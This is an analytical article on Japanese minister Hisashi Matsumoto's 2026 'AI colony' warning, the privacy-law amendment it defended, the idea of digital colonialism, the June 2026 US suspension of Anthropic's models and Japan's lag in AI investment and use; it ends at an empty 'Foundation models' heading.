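# The "AI colony" warning by Japan's digital minister and the data law it defended

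## The warning of 5 June 2026 and the bill it defended

At a press briefing on 5 June 2026, Hisashi Matsumoto, then Japan's digital minister, said Japan had to "press ahead with AI development, or we'll end up becoming an 'AI colony'". He appears to have meant a country that depends on AI built and controlled abroad because it did not build its own. He was defending a government bill to amend the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, Japan's general privacy law. The bill lets AI developers train models on personal data, including medical and criminal records, without the consent of the people concerned. Parliament passed it on 10 July 2026, and its main parts must take effect by 16 July 2028.

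Matsumoto warned that Japan would put its independence at risk if it was slow to loosen its privacy rules. This argument has higher stakes than a promise of better medicine or new business, which a minister could also use to defend looser rules. Whether slow reform would have that effect depends on a good deal that he left unsaid.

### What Matsumoto said

The English wording comes from Reuters' *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind* (2026), which AsiaOne (2026) carried under the same title. The report quotes Matsumoto directly twice. In the quotation that made the headlines, he hoped that "many Japanese people" would understand the need to press ahead, so he was addressing the public rather than the reporters. In the other, he said that AI development was moving so fast that "Japan can't afford to fall behind", and that this was the reason for the bill.

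Reuters does not give the question he was answering or his words in Japanese. The Digital Agency, the ministry he headed, posts summaries of such briefings only in Japanese, and English pages such as *Press Conference by Minister Matsumoto (June 12, 2026)* refer readers to the Japanese version. The phrase reported abroad is therefore very probably a translation, so the exact connotations of the English word "colony" are weak evidence of what he meant.

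Some of what readers took from the remark is also other people's interpretation. The phrase "new form of colonialism" in the report's opening sentence is the reporter's, not a quotation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Japan risks becoming an ‘AI colony’, its digital minister warns*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, took the remark as a claim about sovereignty, meaning that a country that cannot build its own AI ends up dependent on systems and rules that others set. That is the natural reading, and the two quotations do not contradict it. But Matsumoto did not say who the colonial power would be, or how access to medical records would keep it away.

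The minister's government had courted investment and technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AsiaOne's copy of the report. It was also backing Japanese companies, including the investment group SoftBank and the cloud provider Sakura Internet, to build models and computing capacity at home. Many governments shared the concern about dependence, and in the same week the European Union presented a package meant to reduce its own reliance on American technology companies.

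Matsumoto was an emergency doctor before he became a minister. He also held a second Cabinet post. The minutes of the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council (デジタル行財政改革会議, 2026) for 7 July list him as minister for that reform programme and Kimi Onoda as minister for AI strategy. So the warning about Japan's place in AI came from the minister defending the data bill rather than the minister responsible for AI strategy.

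He no longer holds the post, as Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi reshuffled her Cabinet on 17 September 2026. *高市早苗新内阁成员名单公布* (2026), published by Phoenix (凤凰网), lists Toshiharu Furukawa as digital minister. Furukawa was still in office in mid-November, when Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞) profiled him in *古川俊治デジタル相はどんな人か* (2026). He is a surgeon and a lawyer, and has sat in the upper house for Saitama, the prefecture north of Tokyo, since 2007. An independent regulator will write most of the law's detailed rules, which limits the effect of the change of minister.

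### The law and its consent rule

Parliament passed the personal information law in 2003, and it came fully into force in 2005. It governs how businesses, and since a 2021 reform public bodies too, may use information about identifiable people. A clause added in 2015 requires a review every three years. According to the health ministry's slides on the law's history, *個人情報保護法 令和２年改正及び令和３年改正案について* (2021), the reviewers must take account of international trends, advances in information technology, and the creation and growth of new industries. Industrial competitiveness was therefore a proper subject for the review long before the "AI colony" warning.

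The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (the Commission), was created by the same 2015 amendments. It enforces the law and writes the rules that fill in its gaps. The Commission secretariat's *令和３年改正個人情報保護法について* (2022) describes the Commission as an independent regulatory body. It explains that a single authority should supervise both the public and private sectors because, with the new Digital Agency, government offices were bound to handle more data and more kinds of it.

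The law gives stricter treatment to some facts about a person, which it calls "personal information requiring special care", or sensitive personal information. According to a briefing paper by Nerima ward (練馬区, 2022), one of Tokyo's municipalities, the main examples are race, creed, social status, medical history and criminal record, and local governments may extend the category by ordinance to suit local conditions.

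Before the 2026 amendments, a business needed consent both to collect sensitive personal information and to pass personal data of any kind to a third party. The exceptions were narrow. *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (Watanabe [渡邉], 2026), a lawyer's article-by-article newsletter on the new statute, gives the old wording of one group of them. A business could do without consent where this was necessary to protect someone's life, body or property, to improve public health, or to help bring up children in good health, but only if consent was also difficult to obtain. A hospital that wanted to give patient files to a company building a diagnostic model would not easily qualify. It could usually reach its patients, so it had to ask them or anonymise the files, an option Parliament had created in 2015.

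The bill added a new exception at both points for data used only to produce statistics or other general patterns, and the government counts AI training among these uses. Matsumoto was defending this statistical-use exception. The bill also included special rules for facial-recognition data and for children under 16, direct duties for contractors that process data for others, and the law's first administrative fines. Watanabe describes the design as opening the entrance and strengthening the exit, and objects to calling it simple deregulation. That seems right for the statute as a whole, but it is a weaker answer to people who object to opening the entrance.

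### How the bill became law

The bill had been in preparation for more than two years when Matsumoto defended it. The Commission recounts its history in *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026), the policy paper of 9 January 2026 on which the bill rests. The Commission began its three-yearly review in November 2023, and in March 2025 it published its thinking on the open questions and invited comments. Since December 2024, a study group under the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council, in which Matsumoto later served as minister, had also been working on how Japan could make more use of data generally. In June 2025 the Cabinet adopted a basic policy on the subject that aimed to bring an amendment of the personal information law to parliament soon. The regulator's review and the Cabinet's drive for data use had therefore joined well before Matsumoto made the "AI colony" remark, and the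 bill's text was already finished by then.

The table lists the bill's other stages. The dates come from Watanabe, and the party votes from Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law* for the lower house and *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) for the upper house.

| Date | Step | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | Cabinet approves the bill and sends it to parliament | | |
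| 21 May 2026 | Lower house committee passes it | | |
| 26 May 2026 | Lower house passes it | Liberal Democratic Party, Japan Innovation Party (the two governing parties); Democratic Party for the People | Centrist Reform Alliance, Sanseito |
| 8 July 2026 | Upper house committee passes it | | |
| 10 July 2026 | Upper house passes it; the bill becomes law | The governing coalition; Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito, Japanese Communist Party |
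| 17 July 2026 | Promulgation as Act No. 56 of 2026 | | |
| 17 January 2027 | Some penalty provisions take effect | | |
| 16 July 2028 at the latest | Main parts take effect, including the statistical-use exception and the fines | | |

The opposition split in both chambers, with the Democratic Party for the People backing the bill and Sanseito opposing it. Jiji does not record how Team Mirai or the Communists voted in the lower house.

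Matsumoto spoke on 5 June, after the lower house had voted on the bill and about five weeks before the upper house did, when public unease could still have hurt the government. Reuters reported that the upper house was already debating the bill, while Arai (荒井, 2026), in *個人情報保護法における個人情報の取り扱いに関する意見書について*, dates the start of debate in the full chamber to 12 June.

Arai's draft opinion for the city assembly of Shiroi, in Chiba prefecture, is one example of that unease. Arai asks that nobody pass on personal information without the person's agreement, whatever the circumstances. Arai's main fear is that data gathered for AI development would leak to organised criminal groups, and that nobody can erase information once it is out. Opposition parties in the national parliament also raised the risk of leaks. The office of Ryo Koriyama, a Constitutional Democratic politician, made a broader complaint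 in a set of slides (郡山りょう事務所, 2026). It argued that Japan had built up protection through a series of earlier amendments, with consent as the principle and limited exceptions, and that the bill could tip the system towards circulating data without the person's involvement. On the day of the final vote, Jiji Press reported that opponents objected because they were still concerned that the change could disadvantage the public.

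A committee in each house attached a 14-point resolution to the bill. Such resolutions do not bind the government, but they are a guide to the rules the Commission will write. Watanabe's earlier newsletter, *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の成立のご報告* (2026), prints the two side by side, and they differ on a point close to Matsumoto's. In May the lower house committee asked the government not to let a restrictive reading of "statistics" shrink the exception in practice. The upper house committee, which voted in July, a month after the warning, dropped that request and asked for a proper reading that neither chills AI development nor leaves people's rights unprotected. It also rejected an amendment to take sensitive personal information out of the exception. Its resolution shows no sign that the warning persuaded anyone in the upper house to want a looser law.

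### The warning as an argument

Matsumoto stated his conclusion but very little of the reasoning behind it, so testing the warning means supplying the missing steps. The six below are a reconstruction, and he might have put some of them differently.

1. Japan is behind in AI. Matsumoto spoke only of not falling behind, which leaves open whether it has already happened. The Cabinet Office was blunter in its *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, a summary of an earlier bill to promote AI, where it wrote that Japan's development and use of the technology were lagging.

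2. A country that is behind comes to depend on AI that others build and control, and this dependence is bad enough to deserve the name "colony". Every country imports technology, so the word has to mean something worse than importing.

3. More personal data would help Japanese developers to catch up. The alternative is that they mainly lack something else, such as computing power, money or engineers, in which case medical and criminal records would do little for them.

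4. The consent rules are what keeps that data away from them. Sim, in *Japan Relaxes Data Protection Rules to Accelerate AI Innovation*, a report in the trade press, states this as a fact: the old rule was making life difficult for research and business that rely on large datasets. Supporters of the bill need it to be true on a scale that matters for the whole industry.

5. The gain stays in Japan. Neither of the quotations touches on this. Yet if foreign companies can use the exception as easily as Japanese ones, the law might strengthen the very suppliers on which Japan is afraid of depending.

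6. The safeguards keep the harm to individuals acceptable. The bill pairs the exception with limits on use and with fines, and its supporters have to show that these work for people whose records go into a model without their knowledge.

Someone can agree that Japan is behind and heading for a dangerous dependence, and still vote against the bill. The bill would remedy the problem only if the data is useful, the consent rules are the obstacle, and Japanese developers end up with the benefit. Even if the bill would work, whether it is worth the risk to the patients and former offenders who supply the data depends on the safeguards. The bill could also be worth passing for medical research alone, even if Japan were never at risk of becoming an "AI colony", but that is a different argument from the one Matsumoto made on 5 June.

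## What it would mean for Japan to be an "AI colony"

Matsumoto said that Japan would "end up" an AI colony, so he did not think that it was one already. He did not explain what a country would lose by becoming a colony rather than a customer. From what he said, the term can't be defined much more exactly than as dependence on AI built and controlled abroad. Foreign control is the most important part of that definition, because importing AI does not by itself make a country a colony.

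### Four kinds of dependence

At its mildest, the phrase can mean that Japan buys its AI from foreign companies, which is ordinary trade even when the bill is large. *Japan's Digital Deficit Raises Sovereignty Concerns*, a nippon.com article, cites official forecasts that Japan's deficit in digital services would again exceed ¥6 trillion in 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, disputes the idea that foreign providers are "draining" the country and argues in *Gains from Digital Services Imports in Japan* that Japan benefits from what it buys. The deficit alone doesn't show which view is right, because a country also runs one when it buys a lot of something useful.

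Japan's dependence on a foreign supplier is more serious the longer it would take to replace that supplier and the more that would stop working in the meantime. Trade has always created some dependence of this kind, wherever one company makes a part that everybody needs. A customer with no alternative pays more and accepts worse terms, but a domestic monopoly could impose the same prices and terms.

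A third possibility is that people abroad decide what the AI may do, who may use it and when it stops. Some of this also comes with trade, since exporters obey their own governments. It goes beyond ordinary trade when the buyer has no replacement. Japanese banks would then run on a system whose terms depend on officials Japanese voters cannot remove. The word "colony" is more than rhetoric in this case, because being governed from outside without a say was a large part of being a colony.

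The phrase can also mean that foreigners take value or data without a fair return. Judging that claim requires a standard of fairness, since paying for a useful subscription is not exploitation. It is also hard to describe Japan purely as a victim when SoftBank is an investor in OpenAI. The stronger complaint concerns data, and critics in parliament were making it when they spoke of a "digital colony". This complaint is in tension with the minister's argument, because people who fear extraction will want less data in circulation, whereas fear of a cut-off may be a reason to give Japanese developers more.

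Japanese officials and analysts tend to run these meanings together. In a white paper, officials at Japan's communications ministry accept that good foreign services speed up digitalisation, but worry that by relying on them Japan may miss the growth in digital industries and weaken its economic security. In *世界が再注目、実現に動き出すソブリン AI*, a paper for the Daiwa Institute of Research, Tanabe (田邉, 2025) uses "sovereign AI" to mean the ability to develop and run AI independently, on one's own data and technology, with minimal outside dependence. Her reasons for wanting it include security, industry, and having AI that fits the country's culture and society. Under her definition, a country with sovereign AI would still import some of what it uses.

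Japan would therefore meet a workable test of "AI colony" if someone abroad could withdraw its AI or dictate the terms of use, and Japan could not replace that AI before serious harm was done. Extraction is a separate grievance, because a company can take a country's data unfairly even if the country could stop using its AI tomorrow.

### Where the idea came from

The comparison is much older than the current generation of AI. The French senator Catherine Morin-Desailly made it in *L'Union européenne, colonie du monde numérique ?* (2013), a report for the Senate's European affairs committee based on six months of work and more than seventy hearings. She concluded that Europe was on its way to becoming a colony of the digital world because it was coming to depend on foreign powers and, she suggested more cautiously, might be heading for underdevelopment. She asked who was trying to find out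 whether Europe would be a producer or only a consumer in the single digital market it was creating.

Matsumoto's fear of falling behind is close to her fear of underdevelopment, but her complaint was broader. She wrote that a few private American companies had come to rival states, and that digital business was capturing value, escaping tax authorities and setting up rules that competed with the law. She also warned that Europe could lose control of its data, which she considered central to its independence.

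Her remedies included using public procurement to support European companies and giving Europeans more control over their personal data. Matsumoto had much the same fear but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about data, so the colony image can be used to argue for either tighter or looser privacy rules.

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias later turned the comparison into a theory they called data colonialism. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they argued that companies now appropriate human life in the form of data much as colonial powers appropriated land and labour. On their account, the colonised are people rather than countries, so a Japanese company could colonise Japanese citizens. If they are right, building AI in Japan would not end the problem, and a law that gives personal records to domestic developers could make it worse.

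Michael Kwet's *Digital colonialism* (2019) is closer to the minister's meaning. Writing about South Africa, Kwet argued that American companies held a kind of imperial power because they controlled the software, hardware and networks on which everything else runs, and that this power led to economic and political domination. But South Africa was much poorer than Japan and had far less to bargain with.

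An obvious objection to this comparison is that it trivialises colonial rule. Colonial powers conquered territory, governed by force and seized land, whereas a Japanese company that subscribes to an American model has signed a contract it can cancel. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing the taking of resources, and do not claim that the violence is the same. That is a fair defence of a theory about data, but a weaker one for a minister trying to pass a bill, who is also using the word's moral force.

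Morin-Desailly partly conceded the point in *La colonisation numérique de l'Europe* (2013), a speech to a cyber-defence symposium that September. She called her title a little provocative but insisted that the digital colonisation of Europe was under way. The objection to the word seems right about the history. "Dependence without a say" would be more accurate, though it would not have made headlines. The situation that the word describes could still be real even if the word is wrong.

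### The American cut-off of June 2026

A week after Matsumoto spoke, the United States government supplied an example. Anthropic, an American AI company, had released two models on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and only vetted organisations could use it. Claude Fable 5 was the same underlying model, released for general use with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model.

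On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, early on Saturday morning in Japan. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody but kept its other models running.

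The US government believed that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. For Japan, who was right matters less than how Washington acted. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes as unprecedented a licence requirement that applies to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. One of the legal grounds was a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order made no exception for allies. According to S&P Global (2026), an official later told a congressional committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

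Japan had only just gained access to this class of model. In May, Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026) cited a Nikkei report that the country's three largest banks would get an earlier version, Mythos Preview. The banks had probably heard this from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, at a meeting in Japan. According to Mondo Visione's *Anthropic And Cybersecurity* (2026), Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 3 June that some Japanese financial institutions were joining Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. Japan's access had therefore depended partly on diplomacy even before export law affected it.

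Accounts differ on how much Japan lost. In *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか* (2026), a report for the Daiwa Institute written while the models were still off, Nitta (新田) and Tanabe (田邉) said that large Japanese banks were having to rethink procedures they were still introducing. Katayama was less concerned. She told reporters on 16 June that Japan was still setting up its test environment, so a suspension was "not necessarily a major issue". She worried more that three days of public release had helped attackers. The transcript, the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), also records that Washington had not yet given Japan a precise official explanation. She hoped for most-favoured treatment if the United States was going to control what information came out.

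Japan also had alternatives. Tests of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, were already starting in late May, according to the Financial Services Agency. On 24 June Katayama met an executive from Google's parent company and then announced that the three banks could use an advanced Google tool, Jiji Press reported in *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google's Advanced AI Tool*. She explained at the same press conference that the tool was CodeMender, which finds software flaws and writes the repairs. Constantin (2026) reported in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* that Sakana AI of Tokyo had launched a model positioned as an alternative to the suspended ones, though that positioning is not evidence that it performs as well.

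The United States eased the order in stages, starting with American organizations. On 26 June it restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 companies and institutions, which The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) describes as American. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The interruption lasted nearly three weeks.

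The result of the two-part test is mixed. Officials abroad could withdraw the AI, and they did so overnight. Japan could replace the supplier quickly, at least for its banks' early work, so it was not an AI colony in June 2026. But the replacements, from OpenAI and Google, were also American, and the same department could have stopped those too. On the day the department eased its order on Mythos 5, OpenAI limited the release of its newest models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. Nitta and Tanabe had thought the measure would most likely remain a one-off aimed at Anthropic, but they had not ruled out controls on all the most advanced American models. OpenAI's limited release is some evidence for those wider controls.

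American officials had to answer questions about the order in Congress, and Mayer Brown notes that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn it. The Japanese government, by contrast, could ask for an explanation and raise the matter at that month's G7 summit. Japan's limited ability to object is the part of the episode that most resembles the minister's warning.

The disappearance of the models supports the minister's fear more than his bill. The models were valuable because they could find flaws in software, and it is hard to see how medical or criminal records would have helped a Japanese company build a substitute. Nitta and Tanabe's advice does not depend on a change in consent rules. They advised Japanese companies to use several suppliers, plan how they would switch if a model stopped, and consider running models for confidential work on their own machines.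 They also thought the government might have to review its AI plan of December 2025, which they read as putting more emphasis on AI for factories and robots than on general models, where Japan was behind.

### Imported models at home and Japanese models on foreign machines

If Japan's hospitals and ministries ran a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on computers in Japan, they would be using AI built by a company in a rival state. On the simplest reading of "AI colony", that ought to be worse than renting a model from an ally.

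Running the model on a Japanese machine is better in most respects, because the developer cannot turn it off. The model also sends no data back to China unless someone connects it to an outside service, so there is little for the developer to extract. If Beijing banned all further releases, the hospitals would not be affected immediately.

They would notice later, as their downloaded copies fell behind newer models. That could happen quickly, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and its successor in June. To keep up, Japan would be relying on Chinese companies to keep releasing their models for free. A downloaded model also retains its developer's choices, including what it refuses to discuss and how it treats politically sensitive history, and perhaps flaws that nobody has found. Retraining can remove some of this, but only if the country has the engineers and computers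 to do it.

A country in this position depends on others for progress but controls what it already has. It does not meet the definition of an AI colony, which requires foreign control as well as foreign origin. The case also weakens one step in Matsumoto's argument. If control is what matters, a country can get a good deal of protection from being able to run, examine and adapt other people's models, without building the best one itself. This protection comes from downloading the model, whatever the developer's nationality. If the country rented a Chinese model over the internet instead, Beijing rather than Washington could cut off its access.

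A model that Japanese engineers trained in Japanese, but that runs on American chips in an American company's cloud, would count as a national model. Even so, a foreign government may be able to stop it more easily than the downloaded Chinese model.

Chips are somewhat like downloaded parameters in that those already installed keep working. A ban would hurt when they needed replacing or when the developer wanted to train a larger model, and the United States has restricted chip exports to China to have that effect. Cloud services are more exposed because the provider supplies them continuously. Until June, the Commerce Department's published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, held that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests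 that legislators thought it lacked that power. The order to Anthropic relied on the department already having it. If the courts accept that, the same reasoning could apply to other cloud services that foreigners use.

Whether this would leave Japan a colony depends on how quickly the developer could move the model. A company that holds its own model's parameters can copy them to another data centre if that centre has enough suitable chips to spare. In March 2026 Matsumoto announced the adoption of five cloud providers, four of them American (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle), according to the Digital Agency's *松本大臣記者会見(令和8年3月27日)* (デジタル庁, 2026). Supporting a domestic cloud company such as Sakura Internet may therefore protect Japan more from a cut-off than building another Japanese model would, if that model has nowhere else to run.

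### The European Union's answer

Politicians in other countries reacted quickly to the June cut-off. Kim (2026) collected their responses in *Mythos Export Controls?*, a report for the South Korean broadcaster SBS. The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that France would adopt a model based on the technology of Mistral AI, a French company, and said that it could not rely on the goodwill of its partners. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that relying too much on particular models creates a vulnerability. The French far-left politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon vowed not to let his country become a digital colony of the United States. He and Matsumoto have little else in common politically, so the colony comparison evidently appeals to politicians with very different programmes.

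The European Union announced its own programme on 3 June, two days before Matsumoto's remark. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) lists four parts: a law on chips, a law on cloud computing and AI, a strategy for open-source software, and a plan for digital technology in the energy system. The European Parliament and the member states still had to agree the two proposed laws. According to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026), the chips law would give governments at most twelve months to deal with permits.

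Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) describes the headline figures as mainly targets for money to be mobilised, rather than public spending. They include an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and very large computing sites. Open-source software would get €2 billion over seven years.

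The European package's premise is close to Matsumoto's. According to Digital Watch's *The EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package and the future of European digital power*, the Commission now treats digital dependence as a strategic weakness that legislation should correct, rather than a market inefficiency that Europe can tolerate. Japan uses some of the same tools. The news report of Matsumoto's warning credited to AFP mentions subsidies and targeted government purchasing for domestic AI. It also links Japan's hopes of better access to American technology to the two countries' security relationship, whereas Europe's package aims to reduce reliance on such access.

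Japan and Europe differed most clearly in what they used the fear of dependence to justify that week. Matsumoto used it to defend a law on personal data. The four European measures deal mainly with equipment, infrastructure and software, and none of them is a privacy law. The Commission had also proposed easing its data rules for AI training, but in a separate package, the Digital Omnibus of November 2025.

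That is the weaker connection. A foreign government can withhold chips, cloud services and access to models, but not Japanese hospital records, which are already in Japan. Looser consent rules might still help Japanese developers build models good enough to replace foreign ones, which would help Japan on the second part of the test. But the rules would not help if a foreign government cut off access to the machines those models run on.

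## How far behind Japan is in AI

A year before Matsumoto's warning, Japan's Cabinet Office made a one-page case for a bill to promote AI. It wrote that private investors had put about $67.2 billion into AI in the United States in 2023, $7.8 billion in China and $0.7 billion in Japan, which ranked 12th. It also cited a survey in which 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), compared with 46% in the United States.

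The page also cited public unease as a reason to legislate. Only 13% of people in Japan thought existing rules made AI safe to use, and 77% wanted regulation, a larger share than in the United States, Germany or China. The government therefore promised a law that would both encourage AI and manage its risks.

Parliament passed the AI law on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The law sets up a strategy headquarters that includes every minister and is led by the prime minister. It also requires an AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted in December 2025. The plan aims eventually to have 80% of the public using AI, and to attract about ¥1 trillion of private money for research and development. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the law doesn't fine those that fail to.

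The figures behind the law are now out of date.

| Measure | Japan, in the government's case | US, in the government's case | Japan, latest | US, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | $0.7 billion (2023) | $67.2 billion (2023) | $1.1 billion (2025) | $285.9 billion (2025) |
| Individuals who have used generative AI | 9% | 46% | 59% | 76% |
| Companies using generative AI at work | 47% | 85% | 86% | 91% |

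Stanciuc reported that, by the government's own assessment, Japan trails even some smaller economies in AI and the gap has been widening every year. The gap has widened in investment, where the American total went from just under 100 times Japan's to almost 260 times, but the assessment is wrong about use, where Japan has closed more than half of the gap with the United States.

### Investment

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, ranks Japan 14th in total AI investment for 2025, behind South Korea and Belgium.

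Population explains some of the difference, since the United States has about 342 million people and Japan about 123 million. But American investment still came to roughly $836 per person, more than 90 times Japan's roughly $9. Japan also trailed Britain, at about $85 per person, and South Korea, at about $34.

But the measure also gives about $9 for China, the same as Japan, and China is the only serious rival to the United States in building models. So it must be missing a good deal. It leaves out government money, and Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. It also leaves out takeovers, share offerings and what established companies spend on their own research. That last omission probably matters in Japan, where much of the work is done inside large companies. Japan's information and communications industry spent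 about ¥4.0 trillion on research in fiscal 2024, according to the communications ministry's summary of its 2026 white paper. The ministry does not say how much of that went to AI.

The investment figures are also based on the location of the company receiving the money, not the investor. In March 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion in a round led by Japan's SoftBank. The round was about 36 times all private investment in Japanese AI companies that year, and it presumably counts towards the American total. SoftBank is also a partner in Stargate, a joint venture with OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX that plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on data centres in the United States by 2029.

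SoftBank is also a very large customer of OpenAI. In February 2025 it said it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for its group companies. Japan therefore seems to have enough capital, but it lacks AI companies in which its biggest technology investor wants to put that kind of money.

Japan's weakness is older than generative AI. According to the ministry's summary, Japanese companies' inflation-adjusted investment in information technology roughly tripled between 1995 and 2024, while in the United States it rose about twentyfold. The two series use different base years for prices, so the exact ratio isn't reliable, but differences in method are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

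### Use

Individual use of generative AI in Japan has risen quickly. In the survey for the communications ministry's annual white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), 58.8% of people in Japan had used it, up from 26.7% a year earlier and 9.1% the year before that. The gap with the United States widened from 37 percentage points to 42, then fell to 17.

A small part of the latest rise comes from the ministry adding people aged 15 to 19 to the sample, 91.7% of whom had used generative AI. Among those aged 20 and over, the figure was 52.2%, still almost double the previous year's. The ministry also drew equal numbers from each age group in an online panel and included nobody over 69, so the sample is younger than Japan's population and the figure for the whole population is probably lower.

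Anyone who has tried a chatbot even once counts as a user. About 30% of Japanese users said they used generative AI almost every day, compared with 48% of American users. That works out to roughly 18% of the Japanese sample and 36% of the American one, so daily use is about half as common in Japan. Among people who did not use text generators, similar shares in the two countries said they saw no need for them, but 38.8% in Japan said they did not know how to use them, against 18.5% in the United States, a problem that more training data for Japanese developers would not solve.

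Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025, reprinted by Stanford HAI, differ greatly from the ministry's survey. They rank the United States only 24th in the world, with 28.3% of people using AI. Japan is not in the top 30, where the lowest figure is 26.5%. The two sources clearly count different things as "use". The American ranking also shows that a country can dominate AI development while its people are fairly slow to adopt it.

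Japanese companies are now almost as likely as American ones to use generative AI for at least one task. The white paper puts Japan at 86.4%, up from 55.2% a year earlier, and the United States at 90.9%. The ministry surveyed only managers at companies with at least ten employees that had already begun to digitalise, so the figures leave out the companies furthest behind.

Japanese companies use AI in a much shallower way, though. In Japan, 27.0% of respondents reported no organised effort to change how the company works with AI, against 1.4% in the United States. About half of the Japanese respondents said their company used AI in research and product development, compared with 92% of the Americans. The most common use in Japan was writing minutes and emails.

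The ministry's examples of text generators, ChatGPT and Gemini, are both American. If those are what the new users have taken up, the rise in use that makes Japan less behind in AI also makes it more dependent on American companies, which would concern someone worried about an "AI colony".

### The digital trade deficit

Japan's deficit in digital services was ¥6.7 trillion in 2025, slightly smaller than the year before. Kugo (久後, 2026) of the Tokyo-based Institute for International Monetary Affairs reports this figure in *国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴* and sees signs that the long rise in the deficit is levelling off.

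It is a poor measure of dependence on AI. The largest part, ¥2.5 trillion, is for professional and management consulting, which also includes online advertising. Telecommunications, computer and information services account for ¥2.4 trillion, and the remaining ¥1.8 trillion or so is mostly for copyright, which includes software licences. The figures do not list AI separately. Japan's sales abroad in the computer category also grew, to ¥2.2 trillion, though Kugo thinks the weak yen explains part of the growth.

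The deficit also does not threaten Japan's ability to pay. According to the industry ministry's review of 2025 trade, Japan had a surplus of almost exactly the same size from foreign tourists, and a ¥32.2 trillion surplus in its current account, which also includes goods and income from investments abroad.

The deficit also leaves out two kinds of dependence that matter more. AI chips are traded as goods, so they aren't counted in it. Using a free chatbot also adds nothing to it, however much a person relies on the service. In the communications ministry's survey, 53.9% of Japanese users said they used generative AI because it was free or cheap. The deficit could therefore be smaller even when dependence is greater.

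### Chips and data centres

Japan buys its AI chips from abroad. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the fast memory used with them. Stanford HAI names no Japanese chip designers, manufacturers or packaging companies in its account of this supply chain.

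To change this, the government promised in November 2024 to provide more than ¥10 trillion of public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. A large share goes to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that plans to mass-produce advanced chips in Hokkaido from 2027. Rapidus would manufacture chips that other companies design, so its success would reduce Japan's dependence on Taiwan more than its dependence on Nvidia.

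Japan is in a much better position in the equipment and materials used to make chips. Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Disco and Lasertec make machines that chip factories need, and Japanese companies supply much of the world's silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings. Japan has lost its trade surplus in electrical equipment. In 2004 it exported about twice as much as it imported, but by 2025 imports were slightly larger, at ¥18.8 trillion against ¥18.5 trillion. But it has a surplus in general machinery, the customs category that includes chip-making equipment, with exports of ¥19.7 trillion and imports of ¥12.3 trillion, according to the industry ministry.

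Data centres are harder to compare because counts don't reflect their size or the equipment in them. Stanford HAI counts 222 in Japan, the tenth-highest number, and 5,427 in the United States. China has 449, fewer than Germany, but is widely believed to have more computing power for AI than Germany does.

Counting data centres also doesn't show who runs them. In April 2024 Microsoft promised to spend $2.9 billion over two years on cloud and AI capacity in Japan, which adds to the computers there that an American company controls. The main attempt to build a domestic alternative is through Sakura Internet, the only Japanese company among the government's five cloud providers. In 2024 the industry ministry offered Sakura up to ¥50.1 billion towards AI computing, and offered SoftBank up to ¥42.1 billion. Sakura and SoftBank still fill their data centres with Nvidia's chips.

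### Foundation models

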